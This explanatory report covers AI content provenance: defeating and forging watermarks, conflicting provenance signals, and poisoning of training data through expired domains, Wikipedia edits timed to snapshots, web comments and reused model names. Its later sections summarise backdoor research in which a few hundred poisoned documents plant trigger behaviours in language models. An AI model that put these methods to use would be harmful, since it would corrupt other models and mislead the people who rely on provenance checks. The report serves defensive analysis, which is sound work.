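Fairly ordinary editing is often enough to defeat a text watermark. According to 樊, OpenAI's detector found the mark in 92% of unedited 400-token passages in one test. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut this to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Anthropic argues that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely, while a rewrite that replaces every word will, at which point it's debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is fair for complete rewrites, but OpenAI's figures suggest that detection can mostly fail with much less editing. Anthropic uses a different method, a version of SynthID, so its mark may fade at a different rate.

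In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson calls ease of removal the main technical drawback of LLM watermarking schemes, including his own. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reported that after Anthropic's announcement a developer released software that he says removes Claude's mark. Aaronson also points to arguments that watermarking should still do more good than harm in practice. Many people who paste AI text will never try to remove the mark, so a detector can catch much casual use even if a determined person can evade it.

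Better engineering may not change this much. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), whose *Watermarks in the Sand* Young and colleagues cite on the weakness of text marks, proved an impossibility result about what they call strong watermarks. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without badly damaging the quality of the content. No such watermark can exist, they showed, under two assumptions:

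- The attacker can tell whether a changed version is still a good response to the original prompt.
- The attacker has some way of making random changes that keep the quality high reasonably often, and enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good response.

A watermark must be limited to a small share of all possible good responses, or its detector would constantly raise false alarms. If an attacker can change a watermarked response enough while keeping it good, the result will probably fall outside that share. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

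Both assumptions look reasonable for an essay, which can be written well in many ways, and they get easier to satisfy as AI models improve. They fit some other cases badly. The theorem guarantees the attacker a good response to the same prompt, but its content may differ from the original, so the result is less useful to someone who needs one exact picture without its watermark. The theorem also does not show that removal takes little effort. An attacker with a good enough unwatermarked model could use that to generate the content instead.

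Image watermarks have also done poorly in practical tests. In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted Erasing the Invisible, a public contest to remove watermarks from images without spoiling the pictures. The winners reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality. That result is two years old and applies to the contest's watermarks, not the ones companies use today.

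More recent work asks whether people erase watermarks without meaning to. Many AI image editors use diffusion, which adds random noise to a picture and then has a model reconstruct a clean image that follows the user's instructions. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, describe the first stage with a standard formula:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x is the marked picture, ε is random noise, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the edit gets stronger. The mark is a faint part of x. If it has one ten-thousandth of the picture's power and a is 0.5, the noise is 10,000 times as powerful as the mark. A detector may still find the mark, because it can add up faint evidence across many pixels. But the model then rebuilds the picture to look natural, and this tends to remove what is left of the mark along with the noise. Someone who only wants to brighten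 a photograph or remove a blemish could therefore remove the watermark by accident.

The mechanism is plausible, and Qi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which regenerating an image removed watermarks from its pixels. But their own paper is theoretical, since they describe their tables of results as hypothetical. They recommend building the watermark into the process that generates the image, or tying it to features that survive a change of style or lighting.

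### Forged watermarks

Forgery can do more damage than removal because it turns a detector's positive result into false evidence. Young and colleagues discuss "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or vice versa. If someone put an AI company's mark on the Balakot photograph, a checker would report that AI had made or processed a real picture of a disaster. If someone put the agency's identifier on a fabricated picture, a checker would retrieve the agency's genuine manifest.

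Someone without the key can produce content that carries the key owner's watermark. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) could both forge and remove the text watermarks of leading research schemes for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80%. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) forged image watermarks using a single marked image.

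Neither team attacked the marks now in Claude or ChatGPT, so these figures may not apply to them. The experiments do show that a low false-alarm rate does not protect against forgery. The table above gives the odds that an unmarked picture matches 24 or 28 bits by chance, but a copied mark could match all 32. A study for the European Commission (2026) makes the same distinction by including how hard a mark is to learn and forge in its criteria for judging text marks.

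A watermark can also mislead when nobody has forged anything. If a journalist writes an article in Urdu and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every word. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* warns that the company's detector may flag an entire document when AI generated only part of it.

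### Defences, and what they cost

The simplest protection is to restrict access to the detector. Someone who can query it without limit may learn from the results how to defeat the watermark, which security researchers call an oracle attack. OpenAI limits how often customers can use its image and audio checks and forbids them to use repeated queries to reverse-engineer a watermark. But restricting access also prevents some teachers, editors and dataset developers from checking content when they have good reason to, and makes it harder for outsiders to measure a detector's errors.

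Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as unique keys or multiple watermarks, before they open a detector to the public. If an attacker learns to defeat a mark that anyone can check, investigators may still find a second one that only they can read. However, if two independent marks each have a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that accepts either one will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. Requiring both reduces that to 0.01%, but then the detector misses the content whenever editing destroys either mark.

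Another defence ties the mark to the content, so that it fails verification if someone copies it to other content. The thumbnail in a recovered manifest allows a simple version of this check, because anyone can see if it shows a different picture. For text, cryptographers have designed marks that embed a digital signature in the choice of words, so that anyone can check a mark but only the key holder can make one. However, an honest edit to the content may also break the mark, and this defence doesn't stop people from removing the mark.

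### Who marks content in 2026?

Until recently, companies treated text as the least urgent case. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gave priority to audio and images. The company had reportedly built a text watermark by then but held it back because people could get around it, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The EU's marking rules changed that, and three companies have now made different choices:

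| Company | Text watermark | Who can check text | Other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On for supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Content Credentials, with a free public checker |
| Mistral | Always on in its Vibe app; off by default in its API and Studio | Anyone, through a public page | Content Credentials on supported file types, with the same public page |
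| OpenAI | On by default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Content Credentials and SynthID on images, SynthID on audio, with a public checker |

Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the mark to one region. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models as old as Claude Opus 3, although some older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes certain generation settings. OpenAI chose a regional launch, so much of ChatGPT's output outside the EU will have no mark. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

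Mistral's decision to open its text detector to the public is the boldest of the three, given the advice from Young and colleagues. It helps people who otherwise couldn't check text, but it also lets attackers test their methods against the detector. Customers who run Mistral's models on their own computers must manage their own keys, and if they lose them, they can no longer recognise their earlier output.

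OpenAI says its public checker accepts images, audio and PDFs. For an image, its developer service reports the manifest and the SynthID mark separately, so a result can show that one survived without the other. It also reports whether a manifest is trusted or only valid.

Even a correct detection of Anthropic's mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. A detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Li Xiang likewise told 樊 that a watermark can provide a lead for tracing a text but cannot measure how much of it AI wrote.

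### What the law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires generative AI providers to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It has applied to audio, images, video and text since August 2, 2026. According to Anthropic, models launched before that date have a transition period, and about 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice. Information Age reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft have also agreed to the rules, which exempt very short text.

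The EU's duty applies to companies that provide AI systems, so it does not by itself stop a newspaper or a social platform from stripping a mark afterwards. China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, require both visible labels and labels in a file's metadata. They also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Because the ban on removal is limited to malicious acts, it does not appear to cover a publishing system that drops metadata while resizing pictures.

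California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU's duty. It requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. CREATe calls the act very similar to the EU's rule, but the act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment extends the act to large online platforms from January 1, 2027. They will have to show users the provenance data they find in content and, as far as technically feasible, may not knowingly strip it.

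## What should a checker conclude when provenance signals contradict each other?

An image can have a valid manifest that describes ordinary photo editing while its pixels contain a watermark from an AI image generator. Manifest validation and watermark detection each examine only one of these signals, so both checks can succeed on the same file while supporting opposite conclusions about where it came from.

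Nemecek and colleagues call this an "integrity clash" and sort images by the results of both checks:

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not detected | Silent zone |
| No | Detected | Fragile provenance |
| Yes | Not detected | Authenticated content |
| Yes, and it discloses AI generation | Detected | Verified synthetic |
| Yes, but it does not disclose AI generation | Detected | Authenticated fake |

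Some of these names are stronger than the signals justify. An AI-generated image that never had a watermark counts as "authenticated content" once somebody signs it, and a real photograph can be labeled an "authenticated fake".

### How well does a joint check work?

Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with an open AI model and prepared four versions of each:

- no watermark and no manifest
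- a 256-bit watermark developed at Meta, and no manifest
- the watermark and an honest manifest
- the watermark and a manifest that reported editing but left out the AI origin

A public verification site described the same picture as AI-generated or as edited by a human, depending only on which manifest was attached. According to the paper, the misleading version could be made without a stolen key because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI generated an image.

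The team also tested whether the contradiction survives everyday handling by degrading the watermarked images with JPEG compression, a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot before attaching the misleading manifest. That made seven sets of 500, or 3,500 cases. Their joint check tests whether the file has a valid manifest, whether that manifest discloses AI generation, and whether at least 75% of the watermark's bits match. It classified every case correctly, including all 2,000 contradictory ones.

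The perfect score is less surprising than it sounds. Unmarked images matched 50.2% of the bits on average, as coin tosses would, while the worst watermarked image still matched 90.2% after degradation. The threshold of 75% means 192 bits out of 256, and an unmarked image would reach that by luck less than once in a quadrillion tries. When the detector separates the two groups this cleanly, the rest of the joint check amounts to looking up the answer in a table. The experiment does establish that such contradictions are easy to find if the watermark survives. It says much less about how a checker would do on the open web, for several reasons:

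- The researchers knew which watermark and which 256 bits to look for. A public checker faces many companies' marks, and may have no access to some of the detectors.
- Nobody tried to defeat the joint check. If a forger removes the watermark first, the image moves to "authenticated content" and the contradiction disappears. The authors consider this arguably more dangerous than the clash itself.
- They signed with a certificate they had made themselves, so the verification site warned that it did not recognise the issuer. A pipeline that accepts only trusted manifests would have rejected all the manifests in the test. The authors reply that a commercial certificate would remove the warning, and the false pictures signed by Nikon and Pixel devices support them.
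- Every image was AI-generated, and no test case combined a valid manifest with an absent watermark.

The last limit seems the most serious for anyone who plans to act on the result. The test included no real photographs, so the 100% figure does not measure how often the joint check would label one as fake.

### Real photographs with AI watermarks

A real photograph can acquire an AI watermark through innocent editing. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a detected SynthID mark means that Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of the file. As with text, OpenAI warns that a detected signal does not show how much its tool changed the content.

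Suppose a picture desk receives 10,000 photographs with trusted manifests that mention no AI. Twenty are wholly AI-generated. Another 200 are real, but somebody removed a blemish with an AI tool that left a watermark, and the program that signed the final file did not record the edit. A flawless joint check of manifests and watermarks would flag all 220, of which only about 9% would be wholly AI-generated.

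An attacker can also create this confusion on purpose, without forging anything. The "reversal" attacks that Young and colleagues describe can exploit how people read the results of a check. In one of their scenarios, the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. With the Balakot picture, the attacker might change a patch of sky. The tool then signs an accurate record that AI modified part of the image. A checker that reads only the watermark reports the picture as AI-generated or modified, and people who want to deny the damage can cite that result.

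Young and colleagues would counter this by having the checker show the manifest, with a thumbnail of the original picture and an outline of the edited region. A reader could then see that AI changed the sky but not the worker or the rubble. This works only if the manifest reaches the reader, so they also ask social platforms to preserve these details.

This is already a practical problem, because members of the public now use watermark detectors. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported the full release of Google's detector for images and videos on October 7. Two weeks later, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. Those who posted the images said they were neither, and Google updated the tool after the investigation.

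Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the people who posted the images may not have known the images' full history. Young and colleagues note that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising. But the wording "made or edited" is a problem even when the detector is right, because it covers both an invented scene and a real one with a blemish removed.

### What counts as high confidence?

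To decide which results a checker should trust, Young and colleagues consider a company that generates media online, signs a manifest, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint. They list 60 combinations of results that a later check could produce. Twenty of these earn high confidence, by one of two routes:

- The file contains a manifest from a trusted signer, and the hash in the manifest matches the file. This accounts for 16 combinations.
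- The watermark leads to a manifest in the company's database, and the hash in that manifest matches the file. This accounts for the other four. In two of them, the file also contains a manifest that does not match, which can happen if an attacker replaced the original.

Of the remaining 40 combinations, 22 are "indeterminate", 10 mean that somebody modified the media, and 8 are possible matches that a person would have to confirm.

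Recovery by watermark therefore qualifies only if the file still matches the hash. The newspaper's resized copy of the Balakot picture would fail, even though its watermark leads to the agency's genuine manifest. Watermark recovery helps mainly when a platform deletes the manifest but leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

That is strict, but a small edit can change what a picture means without disturbing the watermark or even the fingerprint. If someone erased the worker from the Balakot picture, a checker might still recover the agency's manifest, and a reader who saw the agency's name would probably trust the altered version.

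"High confidence" means that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues vouch for the truth of those statements only when a signer they trust, such as Microsoft, both generated and signed the media online. A camera or laptop that signs offline gives much weaker assurance.

Young and colleagues' procedure also stops as soon as it finds a valid manifest with a matching hash, because they see no need to check the watermark as well. None of their 60 combinations pairs a valid manifest with a watermark that contradicts it. They say the list is not exhaustive, but this is a significant gap. If a trusted program signed one of the misleading images from the Nemecek experiment, the procedure would report "media validates" with high confidence. They do mention a related problem, how to verify that the provenance a checker finds is the provenance it should expect, but leave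 it open.

### Should the public see the weaker evidence?

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies give forensic investigators access to the rest. If a public tool shows weaker results, it should clearly distinguish them from high-confidence ones. Most people will not study a label under a picture, so they can easily read a faint or ambiguous signal as "this is fake". Young and colleagues point out that people already use AI detection results to dismiss authentic content.

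Hiding evidence can also mislead people. If a tool shows a valid manifest but suppresses a watermark that contradicts it, the false manifest looks more credible than it should. People may also misread a missing manifest. Young and colleagues expect that as manifests become common, the public may grow suspicious of media without them, including footage of human rights abuses from witnesses who had no suitable device. They suggest that tools might then also need to show when they cannot establish provenance.

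Google and OpenAI both report the manifest and the watermark separately. OpenAI's developer service gives no overall verdict, which avoids a misleading summary, but a developer can still miss a contradiction. If an image has OpenAI's watermark and a trusted manifest from another company's editing program, the service returns "detected" for the watermark and "not detected" for Content Credentials, because the second result covers only AI-generation credentials issued by OpenAI. A developer who stores only those two results will think the manifest is missing. The developer can see the conflict only by checking the separate fields for the manifest's issuer and validation state.

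Google's explanation overstates what a missing SynthID mark shows. On its help page, Google tells users that if the tool finds no mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image. Further down the page, it correctly warns that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations.

European rules give companies less freedom to hide weak results than Young and colleagues' advice might suggest. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), signatories must offer a detector for every marking technique they use, and open it to the public if the public may see the content. Where technically feasible, each result must indicate whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. Companies may restrict detectors for watermarks in free-form text to verified experts, because those are less reliable, and the code encourages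 them to consider tiered access to detailed results. Its section for AI providers gives no guidance for cases where a manifest and a watermark conflict.

The right amount of detail probably depends on where people see it. Young and colleagues' caution makes sense for a label in a social media feed, which people only glance at. Someone who uploads a picture to a checking tool has asked for the evidence and should get both results. In either place, a contradictory watermark should be enough to stop the software from displaying an unqualified "validated", even if the watermark is too weak to justify its own label.

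### What an automated checker could report

The categories from both papers suggest a workable set of outputs. "Trusted" here means a trusted manifest whose hash also matches the file.

| Manifest | AI watermark | Report | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, discloses AI | Detected | "Generated with AI" or "edited with AI", as the manifest states | Show the edited region, if recorded |
| Trusted, discloses AI | Not detected | The same statement, attributed to the signer | None; the mark may have faded or never existed |
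| Trusted, discloses no AI | Detected | "Conflicting evidence" | Read any earlier manifests, then send to a person |
| Trusted, discloses no AI | Not detected | "Signed by this product; no AI use declared" | None |
| Valid, unknown signer | Either result | The watermark result, with the signer shown as unverified | Send to a person if the decision matters |
| Invalid | Detected | "AI watermark found; manifest unreliable" | Keep the reason for the failure |
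| Invalid | Not detected | "Unknown" | Keep the reason for the failure; look for another copy |
| Missing | Detected | "Probably processed with AI; extent unknown" | Look for a stored manifest |
| Missing | Not detected | "Unknown" | None |
| Any | Check could not run | The manifest result, marked "check incomplete" | Try again |

None of these outputs is a verdict of "real", because an AI-generated image can also have a trusted manifest and no watermark, the best results a genuine photograph can get.

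A checker should label "unknown" and "check incomplete" separately. In many of the 60 combinations that Young and colleagues list, the checker could not reach a detector or find a record, and they say several of these failures were probably time-outs. Trying again may settle such a case, but repeating a completed check will usually give the same answer. According to Google, an invalid manifest can result from a software bug or an unsupported version of the standard, as well as from tampering or expiry.

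Software can resolve some conflicts before a person sees them. For example, the newest manifest may list only a crop, while an earlier one kept as an ingredient records the AI edit that the watermark indicates. If the conflict remains, a reviewer can ask the sender for the original file, compare it with the published version and look for earlier copies. OpenAI advises developers to pair automated decisions with human review when the stakes are high.

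Human review works for a picture desk but not for a large training set. If 0.1% of 100 million images had conflicting signals, reviewing those images at one minute each would take about 1,700 hours. A dataset developer can leave them out and lose little, but a court or newsroom that did the same might discard the only photograph of an event.

Nemecek and colleagues suggest adding AI classifiers, which look for traces of generation in the image itself and need neither a manifest nor a watermark. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own classifiers could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had precision below 70% on difficult tests. Images in which AI replaced only one area are harder to classify, and these are often the cases where a manifest and a watermark conflict. A classifier's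 result may help a reviewer, but it is a poor basis for resolving the conflict automatically.

It would be better to prevent the conflict when a file is signed. Nemecek and colleagues propose that C2PA could require signing software to look for an existing watermark before it issues a manifest. An editing program could then record that its input came from an AI model. To find watermarks reliably, the program would need access to every major company's detector, and companies have reasons to restrict that access. The European code may ease part of that problem, because it gives signatories until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal that identifies the right detector.

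## How can a false or outdated source change what a model is trained on?

A web address gives a file's location but is weak evidence of who made the file. The domain belongs to whoever keeps paying for it, and that owner can replace a file at any time or let strangers write on the page. Developers still use addresses as evidence of origin, for example when they block a stock-photo agency's domain or include Wikipedia because they trust its editors.

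Carlini and colleagues released the founding study of this problem in 2023 and published it at a security conference in 2024. Earlier researchers on data poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and studied the damage that would follow. Carlini and colleagues instead asked whether an outsider could get anything into the data at all. They found two ways to do it, each of which violates a different assumption about what an address guarantees.

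### When a domain changes hands

People who download a dataset from a list of web addresses assume they will get the same images that the people who compiled it saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this assumption split-view poisoning, because the compilers and later users see different content at the same address. For example, if a small newspaper closes and lets its domain lapse, anyone can register the name and replace the pictures.

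At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. It could instead have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, another large collection. New datasets can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release someone with $1,000 could already have taken over 0.1% of its images.

To test whether so few images could affect a model, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the researchers tried to get a chosen picture classified as unsafe and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

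They also bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, answering each with a "not found" error. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had done this. In Conceptual Captions, only one domain had both a new owner and changed images, and it belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement to every request. About 183 million LAION-400M images had changed by August 2022, but none of the domains they sampled looked malicious. The search covered only two datasets and is now several years old, so it provides little evidence about what has happened since.

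### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Developers train models on periodic copies of the site, called snapshots, and assume that these copies reflect the volunteers' corrections. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes a bad edit just before the snapshot reaches an article, so the edit stays in the copy even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later.

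Wikipedia's snapshots followed a regular schedule, so an attacker could time bad edits to be included in one. Carlini and colleagues used public edit histories, without editing anything themselves, to estimate that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%, which matters because multilingual training sets tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

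The researchers didn't expect a real attacker to reach 6.5%, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and bans abusive accounts. The figure is better read as a measure of how predictable the schedule was than as a forecast.

### What hashes and delays can do

Published hashes prevent split-view poisoning, provided the download software discards every file that doesn't match. They don't help if the site used cloaking to show the compiler's crawler something human visitors never saw, because the hashes would then match the wrong version.

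The bigger drawback of checking hashes is that they also reject harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had the original Conceptual Captions files from 2018, about 3.3 million images, and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Some 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so a developer who enforced the hashes would have kept a third of the original dataset. The other 1.8 million images still online had changed, presumably almost all for innocent reasons.

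A fingerprint would tolerate such small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's fingerprint. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written jointly with other US agencies and allied governments, suggests that compilers periodically download the files again and remove any that have changed or flag them for review. Reviewing 1.8 million images by hand, at one minute each, would take 30,000 hours. Compilers could avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves, but storage costs, privacy and copyright often prevent this. GPIC's users also avoid the problem because its release contains no addresses.

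For snapshots, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order. An attacker who doesn't know when an article's turn will come has to keep a bad edit in place for much longer. If volunteers take a time Δ to revert an edit and the whole snapshot takes a time T, random ordering protects a share of articles equal to

1 − Δ/T.

With Δ at 2.5 hours and T at 24 hours, that is about 90%. The alternative is to hold the copy back and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither method helps with a subtle edit that no volunteer notices.

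These proposals have been only partly adopted. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study, and six datasets now come with hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most widely used download software. Optional checks can go unused. The researchers' survey found that FaceScrub, an older dataset of faces, already had hashes, but nearly all of other people's download scripts for it ignored them.

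| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | Yes, but rarely checked |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | Fingerprints only |
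| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | None |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | None |

The last two came out after the study's first version, so the warning did not make hashes standard practice. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem before publication, but in May 2025 the NSA still described Wikipedia's snapshots as taken at known times.

### A comment inherits the page's address

Hashes are little use for most text datasets, because nobody vetted the pages in the first place. Among open collections, DCLM and FineWeb come entirely from Common Crawl, as do 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3. Their compilers rely on automatic filters, which mostly judge each page as a whole.

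Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how public comments can enter training data under a publisher's web address. Text-extraction software often merges a stranger's comment with the newspaper article it appears under. The comment is then treated as the newspaper's own text, which could give it more influence if models learn to trust particular sources.

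The researchers estimated how likely an attempt to comment on a random crawled page is to end in training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

- 0.034 is the share of pages with comments, in a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl.
- 0.719 is the share of inserted comments that were still there after text extraction.
- 0.055 is the share of the remaining pages that passed Dolma 3's filters. Rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8%, the English-language filter 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of what was left.

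They inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, so no real site received any.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison overstates an attacker's reach a little. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments, including pages where strangers can't post freely. In a larger count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or about 23%, accepted posts without an account. Counting only those would reduce the estimate to roughly 0.03%, less than Wikipedia's share. Since many sites let anyone open an account, the true figure may lie in between, though spam filters would lower it further.

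Advertisements also put outsiders' words on a publisher's page, but they usually load through scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. So Graf and colleagues found no text advertisement among more than a million advertising slots on crawled pages. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared in isolated frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the advertising text outside those frames came from an advertiser. Advertising networks isolate advertisements for their own reasons, so the protection for training data is a side effect.

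### What the comments did to trained models

An attacker who gets material into the training data still needs it to change the model. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text with controlled amounts of material that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Citroen over Renault. They then measured how often each model preferred a sentence favouring that company to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%.

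| Model size (parameters) | Stage | No poison | Poison is 0.001% of text | Poison is 0.1% of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | Before instruction tuning | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million | After | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion | Before instruction tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion | After | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning, the further training on examples of good answers that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift at the highest dose fell from 19 percentage points to less than 3. These results used text laid out like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers used plain prose instead, the largest model showed no lasting effect.

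The doses in this experiment are shares of all text, whereas the 0.13% is a share of documents. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words. If the average page had 750 words, a comment would be 5% of it, and comments on every possible page would make up about 0.0065% of all text. That is between two of the tested doses, 0.001% and 0.01%, which moved the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model by two or three points. This is a small effect for an enormous spam campaign, but the experiment covered only three pairs of companies, and its largest model is tiny by current standards.

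### Why a few hundred documents may be enough

The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training text, in which case a small percentage is less reassuring. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, which should have diluted the poison, but the attack succeeded at every size with 250 poisoned documents, though not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

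Souly and colleagues tested a narrow behaviour. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this kind of hidden response to a trigger a backdoor. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They found the same pattern in smaller experiments, including one that made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

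The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the original training would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting chosen text into the training data, and that the exact number of documents matters less.

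Graf and colleagues connect the two studies by calculating that, at an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final dataset. They think an attacker could do this with automated commenting.

The two results are harder to combine than that calculation suggests. Souly and colleagues added whole documents to the training data without filtering, each containing hundreds of tokens of gibberish, while Graf and colleagues measured whether short, readable comments survived. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting preserved 65.3% of the claims about rival companies but only 1.2% of the gibberish. Neither team has shown a complete attack, from a public comment to a backdoor in a finished assistant.

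Even so, it is hard for a defender to keep the number of bad documents below 250. A filter that catches 99.9% of them still lets 250 through if someone plants 250,000.

Graf and colleagues suggest extracting comments separately from articles, giving less weight to pages that anyone can write on, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what visitors have added. Separate extraction seems best, because it corrects the mistaken assumption about authorship and still lets a developer keep useful comments. Deleting all comments would be simpler, but it would remove the content of forums and question-and-answer sites, which visitors write.

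The NSA recommends looking for consensus, for instance by trusting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites. This would make poisoning harder, but it would also favour pictures that large agencies distribute widely. If only one local newspaper had published the Balakot photograph, a consensus rule would discard it. Copies that all come from the same source are also poor evidence of agreement.

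### Model names that someone else can register

Developers often start from a model someone else trained, and many download it by name from the hosting site Hugging Face. The name consists of the owner's account name and the model's title. If the owner deletes the account, someone else can register that account name and publish a different model under the same full name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this model namespace reuse. Expired domains create the same problem, because software keeps using a name after its owner has changed.

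When an owner transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so existing software keeps working. But if the old account disappears and someone else registers its name and publishes a model under the old title, the redirection stops and those requests reach the new model instead. SC Media noted that this switch may attract less suspicion because users never see an outage.

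The consequences can be worse than with a swapped image, because a model's files can include code. Unit 42 found that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still listed models under abandoned names. It registered some of those names, published test models under them, and gained access to the computing environments that ran the models, then removed the harmful code. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. These were demonstrations, and Unit 42 does not report that criminals had used the method.

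After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners have disappeared, and it now blocks users from deploying those models from its catalogue. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describes no comparable fix by either company. It warned that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk.

Developers can protect themselves by requesting one exact version of a model, identified by a code that a new owner's version would not share. This works like a hash but causes far fewer false alarms, because a published version of a model, unlike the pictures on a website, normally stays the same. Developers then have to choose to adopt each update. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends checking the model and keeping a private copy.

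### Do provenance marks keep synthetic media out of training sets?

A developer might want to exclude AI-generated pictures from a training set, for example to avoid teaching a new model an older one's mistakes. Content Credentials and watermarks seem suited to this. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a standard label for AI output that a filter could read. It also proposes signing whole datasets, with a hash for each file, and links to a small demonstration. The NSA recommends Content Credentials for tracking where training data came from.

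Both documents advise developers on what they could do, but neither shows that a developer has used the marks to filter synthetic media out of a large training set. There seems to be no public account of a developer doing so. Companies may do this privately, particularly with watermarks that only they can read.

We can therefore only infer what such a filter would achieve. Suppose a collection has 100 million images, of which 20 million are AI-generated, and only 10% of those still have a readable mark. The filter would remove 2 million images and reduce the synthetic share from 20% to about 18%. The main danger is that the developer then describes the collection as free of AI images. Filtering by watermark would work better than filtering by manifest, but the developer would need access to each company's detector.

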